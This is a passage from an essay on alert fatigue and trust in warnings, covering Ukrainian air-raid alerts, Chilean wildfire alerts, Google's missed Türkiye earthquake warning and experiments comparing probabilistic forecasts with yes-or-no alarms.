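People may have moved less because they had found better places to shelter. Van Dijcke and colleagues checked whether people were going to nearby basements by looking at the altitude of their devices. It fell after alerts in March and April, as expected if people were going downstairs, but barely changed after alerts in later months. This is fairly good evidence against a switch to basements, though not conclusive, because satellite positioning works badly underground and people in the deepest shelters may have dropped out of the data.

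Another possibility is that people stayed indoors and followed the "rule of two walls," keeping at least two walls between themselves and the outside. To test this, Van Dijcke and colleagues repeated the analysis with devices that were at least 100 metres from home, and with devices that kept moving throughout the period around the alert. The response faded in almost the same way. But someone away from home may be in an office, where the rule works just as well. The second test is weaker, because it excludes anyone who sheltered by stopping. The researchers' better argument is that the government was already publicizing the rule by 16 March 2022, so people probably knew about it before their response faded. Even so, some may have known the rule in March and come to prefer it only after weeks of running to shelters.

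The researchers also asked whether people had learned that the alerts were unreliable. They split alerts into two groups by how often recent alerts in the same area had been false, using windows of 3, 7 and 14 days. If people were adjusting to the quality of local alerts, the response should have faded less where fewer were false. It faded about equally in both groups.

That makes it unlikely that people were closely tracking their area's recent record, but a cry-wolf effect is still possible. As with tornado warnings, even a correct alert reached far more people than the danger did. After several months, people everywhere may have learned that an alert rarely meant an explosion nearby. Their response would then fade at a similar rate whether their area's record was slightly better or worse than the median.

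To test for fatigue, Van Dijcke and colleagues compared areas by how long they had spent under alert in the previous 21 days. Early in the war this made little difference. Later, people in areas with more time under alert responded less, as expected if they were fatigued, but the gap was modest, and the researchers call the extra decline "marginally greater". The response also faded in areas with below-median exposure, so differences in recent exposure account for only part of the decline. Distrust could explain part of the gap, because people who spent more time under alert may also have experienced more false alarms, and the comparison did not hold the share of false alerts fixed.

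Two other results in the study suggest that beliefs about danger mattered. When the government issued special nationwide warnings about credible threats around public holidays and days of remembrance, people responded about 50% more strongly to the ordinary alerts. Within the same alert region, people 275 kilometres farther from the front line responded about half as strongly. Both groups had received the same alerts, so the number of alerts cannot explain the difference. Many people had probably come to see an ordinary alert as a weak sign of danger to themselves, which could be a reasonable judgement, a dangerous habit, or some of both.

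Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that people's response to the alerts prevented between 1,269 and 1,617 civilian casualties. The lower figure assumes that some people would have sheltered even without alerts. These estimates equal 35–45% of the casualties that occurred, or about 26–31% of those that would have occurred without the alerts.

They also estimate that if people had kept responding as strongly as in the first months, a further 8–15% of the observed casualties would have been avoided. Both estimates depend on a link, measured early in the war, between more movement after an alert and fewer casualties. The second estimate is too high if people moved less later because they were sheltering well indoors. The first is more reliable because people clearly did respond to the alerts, but its size still depends on how much the movement protected them.

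### Two days of wildfire alerts in Chile

During a wildfire in Chile, people's response to evacuation alerts seems to have faded within a day. The fire broke out in the Valparaíso region on 2 February 2024 and killed 137 people. Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts*, used data from about 580,000 devices to count the phones connected to each mobile tower every 15 minutes. Within an hour and a half of the first evacuation alert, at 16:45, the number of connected phones had fallen by about 80%. The first alert on the following day had no visible effect, which the researchers interpret as possible alert fatigue.

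They measure the change with an index, (*n* − *b*) / (*n* + *b*), where *n* is the number of phones connected to a tower and *b* is the usual number at that time of day. An index of −0.87 means the count has fallen to 0.13/1.87, or about 7%, of normal. The table converts the lowest average values on the first day into approximate percentage falls.

| Socioeconomic level of area | Fall in warned areas | Fall in areas without a warning |
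|---|---|---|
| Low | 93% | 64% |
| Medium | 89% | 72% |
| High | 96% | 90% |

The right-hand column is hard to believe as a measure of evacuation. If people were fleeing the warned areas, some of the other towers should have gained phones, but those towers lost most of theirs. Many people may have left the region as a precaution, but a power cut or a failing network would produce the same pattern, and Elejalde and colleagues do not mention checking for either.

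The 16:45 alert told people to leave one sector of one municipality, and it covered only two of the towers the researchers count as warned. The next alerts to add new places went out at 18:30 and 18:45 and covered 43 more towers. But by 18:00, at least four-fifths of the towers at every socioeconomic level had already lost half their phones. Most of those phones' owners could not have been obeying an alert about their own neighbourhood. They may have seen the smoke, heard about the first alert from someone else, or lost their connection.

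Alert fatigue is therefore only one of several explanations for the weak response on the second day. Many people had already left home or watched the fire for hours, so they may have learned little from another message. Places first warned on the second day also showed no response comparable to the first day's, even though their residents had received no earlier alert about their own area. Some response did continue, with phone counts in the high-level areas falling about 40% below normal later that day. The Ukrainian data are much better evidence of a fading response, because they cover thousands of alerts over six months and show movement directly.

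### Switching the alerts off

People who are tired of alerts can sometimes turn them off. American authorities sent more than 84,000 Wireless Emergency Alerts, which appear on phones like text messages, in the system's first decade. Local agencies have different thresholds for sending them. Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster warnings, told Nautilus that someone who gets too many missing-person alerts might turn the alerts off and then miss one about a deadly tornado. Frequent alerts from one agency would then keep that person from receiving a rare and important alert from another, even if every alert had been accurate.

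Opting out of alerts is more serious than ignoring one, because people who ignore a siren still hear it and may change their minds when they see smoke or neighbours packing their cars. After turning off phone alerts, people receive no more until they remember to turn them back on, and nothing prompts them to do that during a quiet year.

Opting out of alerts can also mislead researchers. Van Dijcke and colleagues took their location data from other apps, so a Ukrainian who deleted the alert app could still appear in the data as someone who didn't respond. Sirens and social media carried the same alerts, which limits the problem, but some of the apparent fatigue may come from people who never received an alert.

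Seattle disconnected Carnation's sirens in spring 2024, after the regulator wrote that the tests and false alarms had become harmful to public safety. Phone alerts, broadcasts and police loudspeakers remained available. The City of Seattle review describes simulations for another dam with almost identical warning methods. At night, warnings reached 30% of people within 15 minutes with sirens and 5% without, but after 90 minutes they had reached over 99% and 96%. Since the flood would take about 90 minutes to arrive, the reviewers questioned whether Carnation needed sirens at all.

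Carnation wanted the sirens anyway, partly because hikers and people on the river may not get phone alerts. Seattle reconnected them at the town's request and scheduled a full test for 1 November 2025, according to the City of Carnation's *Be Dam Ready* (2025). The new schedule is one audible test a year instead of one a week, according to Seattle Public Utilities' *Tolt Dam Early Warning System*.

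## What a missed disaster does to trust in the next warning

After a disaster without a warning, people may trust the next warning less. They may also take it more seriously, because they now know how bad the danger can be or think that forecasters underestimate it. Researchers have studied the effects of missed warnings far less than those of false alarms. The largest real case is the failure of Google's earthquake alert system to warn millions of people in Türkiye in 2023. Users responded well to its alerts during another Turkish earthquake two years later, but that doesn't show the failure didn't harm trust. In a large experiment on forecasts of extreme weather, misses made people more cautious whether or not they had just received a warning.

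### Why there is less evidence about misses

Researchers have fewer misses than false alarms to study. The detection rate and false alarm ratio given earlier imply roughly six false alarms for every missed US tornado, and most missed tornadoes are weak.

Misses are also easy to overlook, because people notice one only if the event reaches them and they know a warning should have come. The people harmed most by a missed disaster may not survive to answer a survey. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) found only a few empirical studies of how misses affect behaviour.

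Successful warnings get more attention than missed ones, which leave people with no alert to record and share. After two strong earthquakes in Venezuela in June 2026, people shared videos of phones sounding and people rushing outside before the worst shaking (Harvard EPS, 2026).

### How phones detect an earthquake

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts detects shaking with a phone's accelerometer, the sensor used to rotate the screen. An earthquake produces fast, fairly harmless P waves, followed by slower S waves that do most of the damage. When a phone that is plugged in and lying still registers sudden shaking, it sends the reading and its approximate location to Google's servers. The servers look for an earthquake that would explain the pattern across many phones. If they find a good enough match, they estimate its magnitude from the arrival times and sizes of the P and S waves, a Google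 engineer told Physics World. The alert travels over the internet faster than the waves move through the ground, so people farther from the earthquake get more warning.

The system sends alerts when it estimates a magnitude of at least about 4.5. People in areas with weak or light predicted shaking get a "Be Aware" alert, which is an ordinary notification. People in areas with moderate or stronger predicted shaking get a "Take Action" alert, which fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm even if the phone is set to Do Not Disturb.

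The magnitude estimate determines how far each alert goes. If the estimate is too low, the system can detect an earthquake correctly and still fail to alert most of the people in danger. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) explains that waiting for more data improves the estimate but uses up warning time. The magnitude of very large earthquakes is especially hard to estimate because the fault may still be breaking when the first alerts go out.

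### The miss in February 2023

A magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-eastern Türkiye at 04:17 on 6 February 2023, and a second, of magnitude 7.5, followed later that day. Together they killed more than 55,000 people. Google's Android alert system estimated the first earthquake's magnitude at 4.5 after seven seconds, and its estimates never rose above 4.9, according to Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes*. A magnitude 7.8 earthquake releases more than 20,000 times as much energy as a magnitude 4.9 earthquake.

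About ten million people were close enough to the first earthquake in Turkey to need a Take Action alert, which could have given some of them 35 seconds to find safety. Google sent 469 of these alerts, as the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reported in July 2025. Google also sent half a million Be Aware alerts, but these were little help to people who were asleep.

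Other methods did better, at least in simulation. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* simulated how a system based on seismometers would have handled both earthquakes. The system also underestimated them, but by much less.

| | First earthquake | Second earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Actual magnitude | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| Google's highest estimate | 4.9 | 6.3 |
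| Simulated seismometer system's highest estimate | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| Take Action alerts sent by Google | 469 | 8,158 |
| Be Aware alerts sent by Google | about 500,000 | just under 4 million |

Google was slow to explain the failure. In 2023 BBC reporters spoke to hundreds of people in three cities and found nobody who had received a warning before the first earthquake, while Google said it had alerted millions (PreventionWeb's *Google alert failed to warn people of Turkey earthquake*). The company told the BBC that the system had "performed well". A spokesperson correctly told Android Authority (2023) that it had detected both major earthquakes, but this didn't mean it had warned the people in danger.

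Google researchers disclosed the details in July 2025, nearly two and a half years after the earthquakes, in *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones*, published in *Science*. The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed* lists three causes of the failure. The system analysed too short a stretch of data to register the earthquake's full strength. Too many phones sent unreliable readings. The weaker alerts also made phones vibrate, which disrupted the system's measurements of ground movement from those phones.

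Google says it has fixed all three problems. When its researchers replayed the first earthquake with the new algorithm, the system generated 10 million Take Action and 67 million Be Aware alerts. It estimated a magnitude of 7.4 within 24 seconds, according to seismologists quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Android earthquake early warning system proves effective on smartphones*. But the researchers had changed the algorithm after studying this earthquake, so the replay is a weak test of how it would perform in future earthquakes.

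Google reacted much faster to a false alarm in Brazil. On 14 February 2025 it sent people there alerts about an earthquake near the coast of São Paulo, then immediately switched off its alerts in the country and apologized (ITC.ua, 2025). The two cases differ in many ways, but everyone who received the Brazilian alert could check whether the ground had shaken, while only Google knew how many alerts it had sent in Türkiye.

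### The next large test, in April 2025

On 23 April 2025, a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck under the Sea of Marmara, about 75 kilometres from Istanbul. Google alerted more than 16 million users. Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* that 90% of people in the area where shaking could be felt lived in places the alerts reached in time. The median warning was 56 seconds. Most of the researchers work for Google, which also funded the study.

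The top-level Take Action alerts failed again, but with much milder consequences. About 8 million people experienced moderate or stronger shaking, but the alerts covered only about 117,000 of them and arrived 7 to 18 seconds after that shaking began. The system's highest magnitude estimate was 6.04, slightly too low, which kept the Take Action area mostly offshore. Most of the people it missed had already received a Be Aware alert, and the earthquake struck at lunchtime. Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that at night those notifications would not have woken most people.

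A short survey came with the alerts, and 67,056 people answered it, about one in 240 of those alerted. Of the respondents, 92% found the alert useful and 5% found it useless. The survey also asked what they did. In 21% of answers, people dropped, took cover and held on; in 25%, they shared the alert with others; in 36%, they waited or looked for information; and in 18%, they did nothing. Mousavi and colleagues count sharing an alert as an "active response", which brings their total for active responses to 46%, but sharing does not protect the person who does it.

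The survey also asked whether the experience had changed people's trust in the alerts, and those who said they would trust them less were mostly people whose alert had arrived after the shaking. To the user, a late alert is close to a miss, so this is some evidence that misses damage trust. Future trust was more strongly related to the timing of the alert (an association of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to whether people felt any shaking (0.04), though the second figure may be small partly because few respondents felt nothing. People gave these answers just after an earthquake, and the survey did not measure what they did at the next alert.

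People who received no alert couldn't take this survey, but some of them complained online. In *Leveraging LLMs and Social Media to Understand User Perception*, Wang, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse 511 posts on X about the alerts. Only 35 were negative about the system, and 31 of those came from people who had expected an alert and not received one. The study also found that people tended to call late alerts inaccurate, even if the information was correct.

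#### Did the 2023 failure cost Google any trust?

The strong response in 2025 shows that a catastrophic miss does not always ruin a warning system, but the miss may still have reduced trust.

Many of the people alerted in 2025 may not have known about the 2023 failure. Google didn't publish the details until three months after the Marmara earthquake. Before then, people could have learned of the failure only from news reports or by going through the 2023 disaster without a warning. Most of the 2025 respondents were in a different part of the country from that disaster, and Wang and colleagues think the Marmara earthquake may have been many users' first experience of the alerts.

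The respondents were also volunteers who still had the alerts turned on, so the survey would have excluded anyone who lost trust in the alerts in 2023 and turned them off.

Fear could also have hidden a loss of trust. The Marmara earthquake revived memories of the 2023 disaster, according to *Phantom earthquake sensations*, a study of people who feel tremors that aren't there. People who had seen cities collapse on television might take cover at any alert, even one from a system they doubted. A better test would compare how people in the provinces hit in 2023 and people elsewhere in Türkiye responded to alerts before and after the failure.

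### Alerts that people did not feel

Google's users seem quite tolerant of earthquake alerts even when they feel no shaking. Of more than 1.5 million people worldwide who answered the survey, 85% called their alert very helpful. Stogaitis reports that 79% of those who felt no shaking said the same.

But most of these alerts were for real earthquakes, so they were not false alarms in the usual sense. People could read about the earthquake within minutes, much as the South Carolinians who evacuated before Hurricane Fran could see it strike the next state. *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system* (Timmer, 2025) reports only three false alarms among roughly 1,300 events that set off alerts. Most alerts also require little action. In slides presented to California officials, Google estimated that a user would typically get a few Be Aware alerts a year and a Take Action alert once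 every few years. One stated purpose of the weaker Be Aware alerts is to build trust in the system.

In the Marmara survey, people who felt no shaking rated the alert about as helpful as everyone else did, but they were more likely to say they would trust future alerts less. The 79% figure therefore probably overstates how much people would still trust the system after repeated alerts without shaking, especially loud alarms at night.

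### An experiment with misses and false alarms

Experiments can separate the effect of a miss from the effect of the disaster, because researchers can keep the danger the same and change only the warnings. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues did this with 2,000 people in the United Kingdom. Participants played ten rounds, each representing a season of normal or extreme weather. They began each season with 500 points and would lose them all in an extreme season unless they had bought protection. Before deciding whether to buy it, they saw the forecast probability of extreme weather, along with a warning if that probability was 60% or more.

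Participants then named the highest price they would pay for protection. The computer drew a price at random for one of the seasons, and those who had offered at least that much bought protection at the drawn price. This gave participants a reason to answer truthfully. The points in that season were worth up to £5.

For the first nine seasons, one group saw accurate probabilities, which still produced some errors because the weather was uncertain. A second group's forecasts usually overstated the danger, producing false alarms in 48% of seasons. A third group's forecasts usually understated it, producing misses in 47% of seasons. Extreme weather was equally likely for all three groups. In the tenth season everyone received an accurate forecast, and the researchers compared the offers.

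| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Warnings that were false | Silences that were wrong | Average offer after a warning | Average offer after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 25% | 27% | 330 | 170 |
| Prone to false alarms | 58% | 82% | 305 | 170 |
| Prone to misses | 81% | 55% | 349 | 202 |

False alarms made people offer less after a warning, which is a cry-wolf effect. Misses made people offer more when there was no warning, as expected if they had stopped treating the absence of a warning as a sign of safety. Laboratory operators likewise check more when a machine that has missed events gives no alert. But misses also made people offer more after a warning, which the researchers had not expected. All three effects on offers were small, between 0.15 and 0.23 standard deviations.

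The second and third columns, calculated from the published frequencies, make the result more surprising. The group whose forecasts were prone to misses received few warnings, and about four-fifths of them were false, a higher share than in the group whose forecasts were prone to false alarms. If people had judged forecasts by how often they had been right, the misses group should have offered the least after a warning. The false-alarm group should have been very wary when no warning came, because the few forecasts without a warning were usually wrong, but in those cases it offered no more than the group with accurate forecasts.

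The likely explanation is that people learned from what they saw often. In nine seasons, a typical participant in the group prone to misses saw only one or two warnings but seven or eight seasons without one, about half of which were misses. Participants may have concluded that the forecasts tended to be too low and adjusted the next one upward. This also means that the experiment doesn't cleanly measure how misses affect compliance when the warnings are reliable.

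Other studies suggest that misses reduce trust and compliance. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues cite an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) in which fewer false alarms and more misses led to lower compliance, and a survey by Ripberger and colleagues linked perceived misses to less trust in tornado warnings. The findings may differ because people draw different conclusions about the forecaster from a miss. People who think the forecaster always underestimates danger should find a warning more alarming than before, while those who think the forecaster is guessing have little reason to obey it.

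Google's 2023 failure was an underestimate, so on the first view Turkish users should have taken even a Be Aware alert very seriously. Their strong response in 2025 is consistent with that view, but fear, or not knowing about the failure, could explain it equally well.

### Do agencies warn more after a miss?

An agency that has just missed a disaster has a reason to lower its threshold for issuing warnings. If it does, it will issue more false alarms, and the public's response to later warnings will depend on those as well as on the miss.

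The Italian city of L'Aquila is the usual example of how severe the blame can be. In April 2009 an earthquake killed more than 300 people in and around the city, days after an official had reassured residents worried by months of small tremors. A court convicted the official and six scientists of manslaughter in 2012, and appeal judges cleared the scientists two years later. Nobody can predict the day of an earthquake, so the complaint was more about false reassurance than a missing alarm. The trial gave scientists a reason to warn more readily, but also a reason to say nothing in public, which would not add false alarms.

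The evidence that agencies overcorrect is much weaker than the argument that they have a motive to. In Spain, the emergency phone alert came too late during the deadly Valencia storm of October 2024. In July 2025, authorities in Catalonia sent an alert to the region's entire population. Galderic Lastras, a geologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, says these two events made the alert system famous. But different regional authorities were responsible, and the order of events alone can't show whether Catalonia was reacting to what happened in Valencia.

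American tornado forecasters seem to have raised their warning threshold after the deadly spring of 2011 instead of lowering it. They had warned of every EF5 tornado that year, so officials may have worried more about people ignoring warnings than about missing tornadoes. Google doesn't seem to have overcorrected either. Over about three years, it halved the typical error in its earthquake detector's first magnitude estimate, and its top-level alerts still reached too few people in the Marmara earthquake.

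Researchers could test for overcorrection in an agency's records. If the agency lowered its warning threshold after a notorious miss without improving its instruments, its detection rate and false alarm ratio should both have risen.

Some researchers argue that agencies should warn of volcanic eruptions more often. Eruptions with little or no warning killed 63 people at Ontake, Japan, in 2014 and 22 at Whakaari, New Zealand, in 2019. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* what machine-learning forecasts could have saved. In their main Whakaari calculation, a false alarm costs $0.5 million and a missed eruption has a 20% chance of costing $20 million, so a miss costs $4 million on average, as much as eight false alarms. Using the forecasts would have cut total costs by about a third. At Ontake, it would have cut losses by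 about 90%, despite 40 false alarms for a single eruption.

These estimates use hindsight, and the Ontake result rests on one eruption. They also depend on people still obeying the warning after 40 false ones, and Ardid and colleagues say their advice applies only if public trust is kept. If each false alarm led 2% of the hikers who still obeyed warnings to start ignoring them, fewer than half of all hikers would obey the forty-first. Closing the trails with locked gates would help because it would also keep out people who don't believe the forecast.

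Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' experiment suggests another drawback of overcorrecting. False alarms in the first few seasons reduced people's offers in the tenth about as much as recent ones did, while misses affected how people responded to the absence of a warning mainly when they occurred in the last three seasons. If people outside the experiment remember errors in the same way, an agency that lowers its warning threshold after a miss could face distrust from the extra false alarms long after the public has stopped reacting to the miss.

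## Stating a probability instead of sounding a yes-or-no alarm

An agency that can only warn or stay silent has to accept more false alarms if it wants fewer misses. Stating a probability seems to avoid this trade-off, because a forecast of a 30% chance of rain allows for a dry day. In laboratory games, people who see a probability usually make better decisions than people who get only a recommendation, and they lose less trust after errors. But probabilities don't eliminate the cry-wolf effect. Indian coffee farmers answered fewer calls from a forecasting service after a false alarm, whether or not the calls gave probabilities. And in one game, people who saw the probability of a rare, expensive event protected themselves less than people who saw no probability.

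### Calibration

Forecasters are calibrated if the events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Meteorologists call such forecasts "reliable". To check calibration, one sorts the forecasts by stated probability and counts how often the event followed at each one. The table shows this for an invented year of rain forecasts.

| Stated chance of rain | Days with this forecast | Days it rained | Observed frequency |
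|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 120 | 13 | 11% |
| 30% | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| 50% | 60 | 31 | 52% |
| 70% | 50 | 34 | 68% |
| 90% | 35 | 32 | 91% |

It stayed dry on 71 of the 100 days with a 30% forecast, which is about what the forecast implied. One dry day proves a flat forecast of "it will rain" wrong, but it is only weak evidence that a 30% forecast exaggerates the risk. Suppose you suspect that it really rains on only 10% of the days with a 30% forecast. A dry day is 90% likely if you are right and 70% likely if the forecaster is calibrated, so seeing one raises the odds of exaggeration by a factor of only 1.3. Ten dry days in a row would raise them about twelvefold.

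The same forecaster would look much worse if the only options were "rain" and "no rain". With a threshold of 50%, the year in the table would contain 48 false alarms and 42 misses, even though the forecaster knows as much as before. About seven in ten tornado warnings are false, so they are in effect forecasts of a roughly 30% chance of a tornado, but they don't state the probability.

A good forecaster has to be calibrated and also tell wet days from dry ones. It rained on 38% of the days in the table, so a forecaster who said "38%" every morning would be calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

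### Salting the roads

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) compared issuing fewer false alarms with adding a probability as ways to get people to follow warnings. The details are in LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014). The experimenters recruited 388 students and analysed data from 354, excluding those who seemed not to take the task seriously.

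Each student managed road maintenance for 60 winter nights. Every night they saw a forecast of the low temperature and chose to either salt the roads for $1,000 or risk a $5,000 penalty if it froze. At those prices, salting pays on average when the chance of freezing is at least 20%. Most students also saw a recommendation from a computerized decision aid, and half of those students also saw the chance of freezing. A control group of about thirty saw only the temperature forecast.

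The experimenters varied the threshold at which the aid recommended salt. It froze on 18 of the 60 nights, so the number of misses can be calculated from the published counts. The compliance score compares how often students followed the aid with how often the control group's choices would have matched its advice by coincidence. A score of 1.00 means the advice had no influence.

| Threshold for recommending salt | False alarms | Misses | False alarm ratio | Compliance score, advice only | Compliance score, advice and probability |
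|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 | 0 | 68% | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 29 | 2 | 64% | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 18 | 6 | 60% | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 8 | 11 | 53% | 0.99 | 1.00 |

With the two formats combined, students followed the aid significantly less at the 10% threshold, which produced the most false alarms, than at 20% or 30%. They also followed it less at 40%, where false alarms were rarest. LeClerc suspects that missed freezes caused the drop at 40%, which is plausible. The score counts following the aid's advice not to salt as well as its advice to salt, and at 40% the aid advised against salting on 45 nights, 11 of which froze. The drop was probably more in reliance (trusting the all-clear) than in compliance in the narrow sense (acting on a warning).

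Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to compliance, trust or the quality of decisions. Adding the probability to the warning at the 20% threshold improved compliance and decisions. It may also have improved trust, which rose from 2.4 to 2.8 on a six-point scale.

This is a fair comparison of the two options as tested, but it is a weak test of cutting false alarms. The higher threshold reduced the false alarm ratio only from 64% to 60% and tripled the misses. A detector that reduced both kinds of error might improve compliance far more.

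The last two columns show that the probability raised compliance at the thresholds of 20% and 30%, but hardly at all at 10% and 40%. The quality of the advice doesn't fully explain this, because following it every time would have cost the same on average at 10% as at 30%. Students may have compared the advice with their own idea of a risk worth paying to avoid. Those who could see that the aid was recommending salt for a 12% chance of frost had a reason to ignore it. If so, the probability helped them judge the advice and didn't simply make them more likely to follow it.

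The decisions were still not very good. At the 20% threshold, the expected cost per night was $1,050 with advice alone and $991 with the probability added, while following the advice every time would have cost $920. Salting every single night would have cost $1,000, so the average student who got advice without a probability would have done better by ignoring the screen. (Some students did salt every night. The experimenters removed them from the analysis.)

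### A probability, a recommendation, or both

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested a probability without advice, which LeClerc and Joslyn had not done in that experiment. In each of 100 rounds, 240 students chose between risking a loss of 100 tokens and paying a fixed price to avoid the risk. The price was 75 tokens for half of them and 25 for the rest. The chance of a loss changed every round and averaged 50%. Some students saw the chance for that round, some saw a recommendation calculated from it ("take the risk" or "take the cost"), some saw both and some saw neither.

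Without a forecast, the best choice in every round is to buy protection if it costs 25 and take the risk if it costs 75. Bolton and Katok call this the status quo action. The opposite choice, the "siren" action, makes sense only when that round's forecast justifies it. The table shows how often students made each choice when it was the right one.

| Choice | Neither | Recommendation | Probability | Both |
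|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siren: pay 75 for protection | 22% | 62% | 88% | 82% |
| Siren: go without protection that costs 25 | 28% | 68% | 94% | 91% |
| Status quo: go without protection that costs 75 | 77% | 86% | 81% | 83% |
| Status quo: pay 25 for protection | 70% | 87% | 78% | 83% |

An evacuation is most like the top row, since it is expensive and most days don't call for it. Probabilities did much better there than recommendations. They did equally well at getting people to drop cheap protection they didn't need, so they seem to be better at getting people to change a habit, whether that means taking more protection or less. Recommendations were better at getting people to stick with a habit. Giving people both formats captured most of the advantage of each, and the results didn't differ significantly from those of the better single format in any row.

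Past errors explain part of the gap. Students became less willing to take the siren action as errors accumulated, especially if they saw only recommendations. The published regression implies that each earlier error cut the odds of obeying a siren forecast by about 9% with a recommendation alone, and by about 5% when students could see the probability. (An error here is any forecast that pointed to the wrong choice, whether a miss or a false alarm.) A recommendation to pay 75 tokens looks the same whether the chance of a loss is 76% or 99%. Someone who sees "76%" knows to expect a wasted payment about one time in four, while someone who sees only "take the cost" has to learn this from experience.

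In a follow-up with 118 students, Bolton and Katok explained to some of them exactly how the recommendation was calculated to take uncertainty into account. This explanation made no significant difference to what the students chose, but adding the probability did.

Other research mostly supports this. Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities*, gathered 327 studies for a review that they planned to keep updating. Nearly all the studies that compared forecasts with and without probabilities found that people who saw a probability made better decisions, trusted the forecast more or understood it better. The journal version, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, adds that this depends on forecasters presenting the number well.

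### Forecasts that change from one day to the next

Forecasters usually issue a storm forecast days ahead, and each new run of the weather models can change it. They sometimes hold back an update because they worry that revising the forecast will make the public trust them less. In October 2016, forecasters warned western Washington State of destructive winds on the coming Saturday. By late Friday the danger was clearly receding, but they didn't immediately downgrade the public forecast. The extreme winds never came, and critics called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

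Burgeno and Joslyn, in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (2020), tested whether people trust forecasts less when they change. Students advised schools on whether to close on a Wednesday, using one snow forecast from Monday and another from Tuesday. In the first experiment, with 363 students, average trust on a six-point scale was 3.21 when the two forecasts agreed and 3.07 when they differed. A wrong forecast lowered trust more, from 3.35 to 2.93. When Tuesday's forecast was wrong, whether it differed from Monday's made no significant difference to trust.

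In *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2023) repeated the task with 398 other students and more realistic forecasts, taken with small changes from the records of a real storm. This time, trust rose slightly when the forecast changed. They suggest that a changed forecast alerts people to the uncertainty and makes them more cautious. The two results point in opposite directions, so the safest reading is that changing a forecast has a small effect that depends on the details. Either way, it's hard to justify keeping a forecast that the forecaster no longer believes.

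In the first experiment of the 2020 study, half the students saw a probability of six inches of snow or more, but heavy snow followed half the time whether the forecast said 30% or 60%. These probabilities had no detectable benefit. Probabilities did help in the 2023 study, where the experimenters had adjusted them to roughly match the outcomes. Trust fell less with each inch of error, and decisions improved. The comparison isn't clean, because other things changed between the experiments, but it fits the idea that people notice whether the probabilities match the outcomes.

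The benefit in 2023 was modest, though. Average trust after the outcome was 3.99 with probabilities and 3.82 without. Decisions improved by about 0.06 points each, in a game where players lost 2 points for closing a school.

### The farmers

Much stronger evidence that probabilities don't eliminate the cry-wolf effect comes from coffee farmers in Karnataka, India. In *Weathering Climate Change*, Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025) first had 1,212 farmers play games for small sums of money. In one game, the farmers saw the chance of rain in two villages, chose where a trader should sell tea, umbrellas or other goods whose sales depend on the weather, and staked one to five points on the choice.

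The computer drew the weather from the stated probabilities, so the forecasts were calibrated and any failed forecast was due to chance. Still, after a round in which the forecast event hadn't happened, farmers picked the better village about 3 percentage points less often, from a starting level of 87.5%, and staked 0.2 to 0.3 points less. Surendra and colleagues also found that farmers who had experienced false alarms in the games offered less money for a real forecasting service afterwards.

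This is harder to excuse than the cry-wolf effect in Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' experiment, where the stated probabilities had overstated the danger, because the farmers were punishing an honest forecaster. But five or six rounds are too few to establish that a forecaster is honest, and a farmer who has met many bad forecasts may reasonably treat one more failure as a warning sign. Before the experiment, only about a third of the farmers trusted the forecasts available to them.

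The researchers then offered a real service that phoned more than 27,000 farmers every five days with a rainfall forecast. They randomly assigned villages to hear either the expected amount of rain alone or the amount and its probability. When the service had predicted rain and none fell, farmers were less likely to answer the next call. The headline estimate is a 15% fall, or 9 percentage points from a base of 61%. Comparing each farmer with their own record halves the fall to 4.5 points, which is probably the better estimate because it removes fixed differences between people who often answer and people who rarely do. Answering fell by 3.4 points after the service missed rain, although there were few misses.

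Surendra and colleagues report that farmers reacted to false alarms whether they heard probabilities or only amounts, so giving a probability doesn't make people indifferent to errors. It may have weakened the farmers' reaction, as it did the students', but the study didn't test whether the effect was smaller in one group than in the other. The games can't be used to check this either, because every forecast in them came with a probability.

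The drop after a false alarm was about a third smaller among farmers whose first five forecasts had all been right. A new service might therefore benefit from launching in a season when the weather is easy to predict.

Teaching people about probability worked less well. To protect trust in the forecasts, the researchers gave some villages an extra call every two weeks explaining that an 80% chance of rain means rain eight times out of ten. These calls slightly weakened the link between forecast errors and unanswered calls, but they also lowered the share of forecast calls that farmers answered by about 3 percentage points. The study estimates that, on balance, the extra calls reduced the answering rate however often a farmer's forecasts had been wrong. The researchers blame "call fatigue", a form of alert fatigue.

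### Small numbers

Most of these games use probabilities between about 10% and 90%. The probability of a disaster is usually below 10%, and stating such a low probability can reassure people who ought to act.

LeClerc tested this on 286 students with a harder version of the road-salting game. On one night, the temperature might drop to 0°F (−18°C) or below. Students could buy a special salt treatment for $2,000 or risk a $12,000 penalty, so the treatment was worth buying if the chance of such cold was at least 17%. All the students saw a temperature forecast. Some also saw the probability of such cold, and others saw how much greater the odds were than on a typical winter night. The table shows how many bought the special treatment.

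| Chance of 0°F or below | Temperature only | With probability | With odds compared to a typical night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (treatment not worth buying) | 28% | 15% | 41% |
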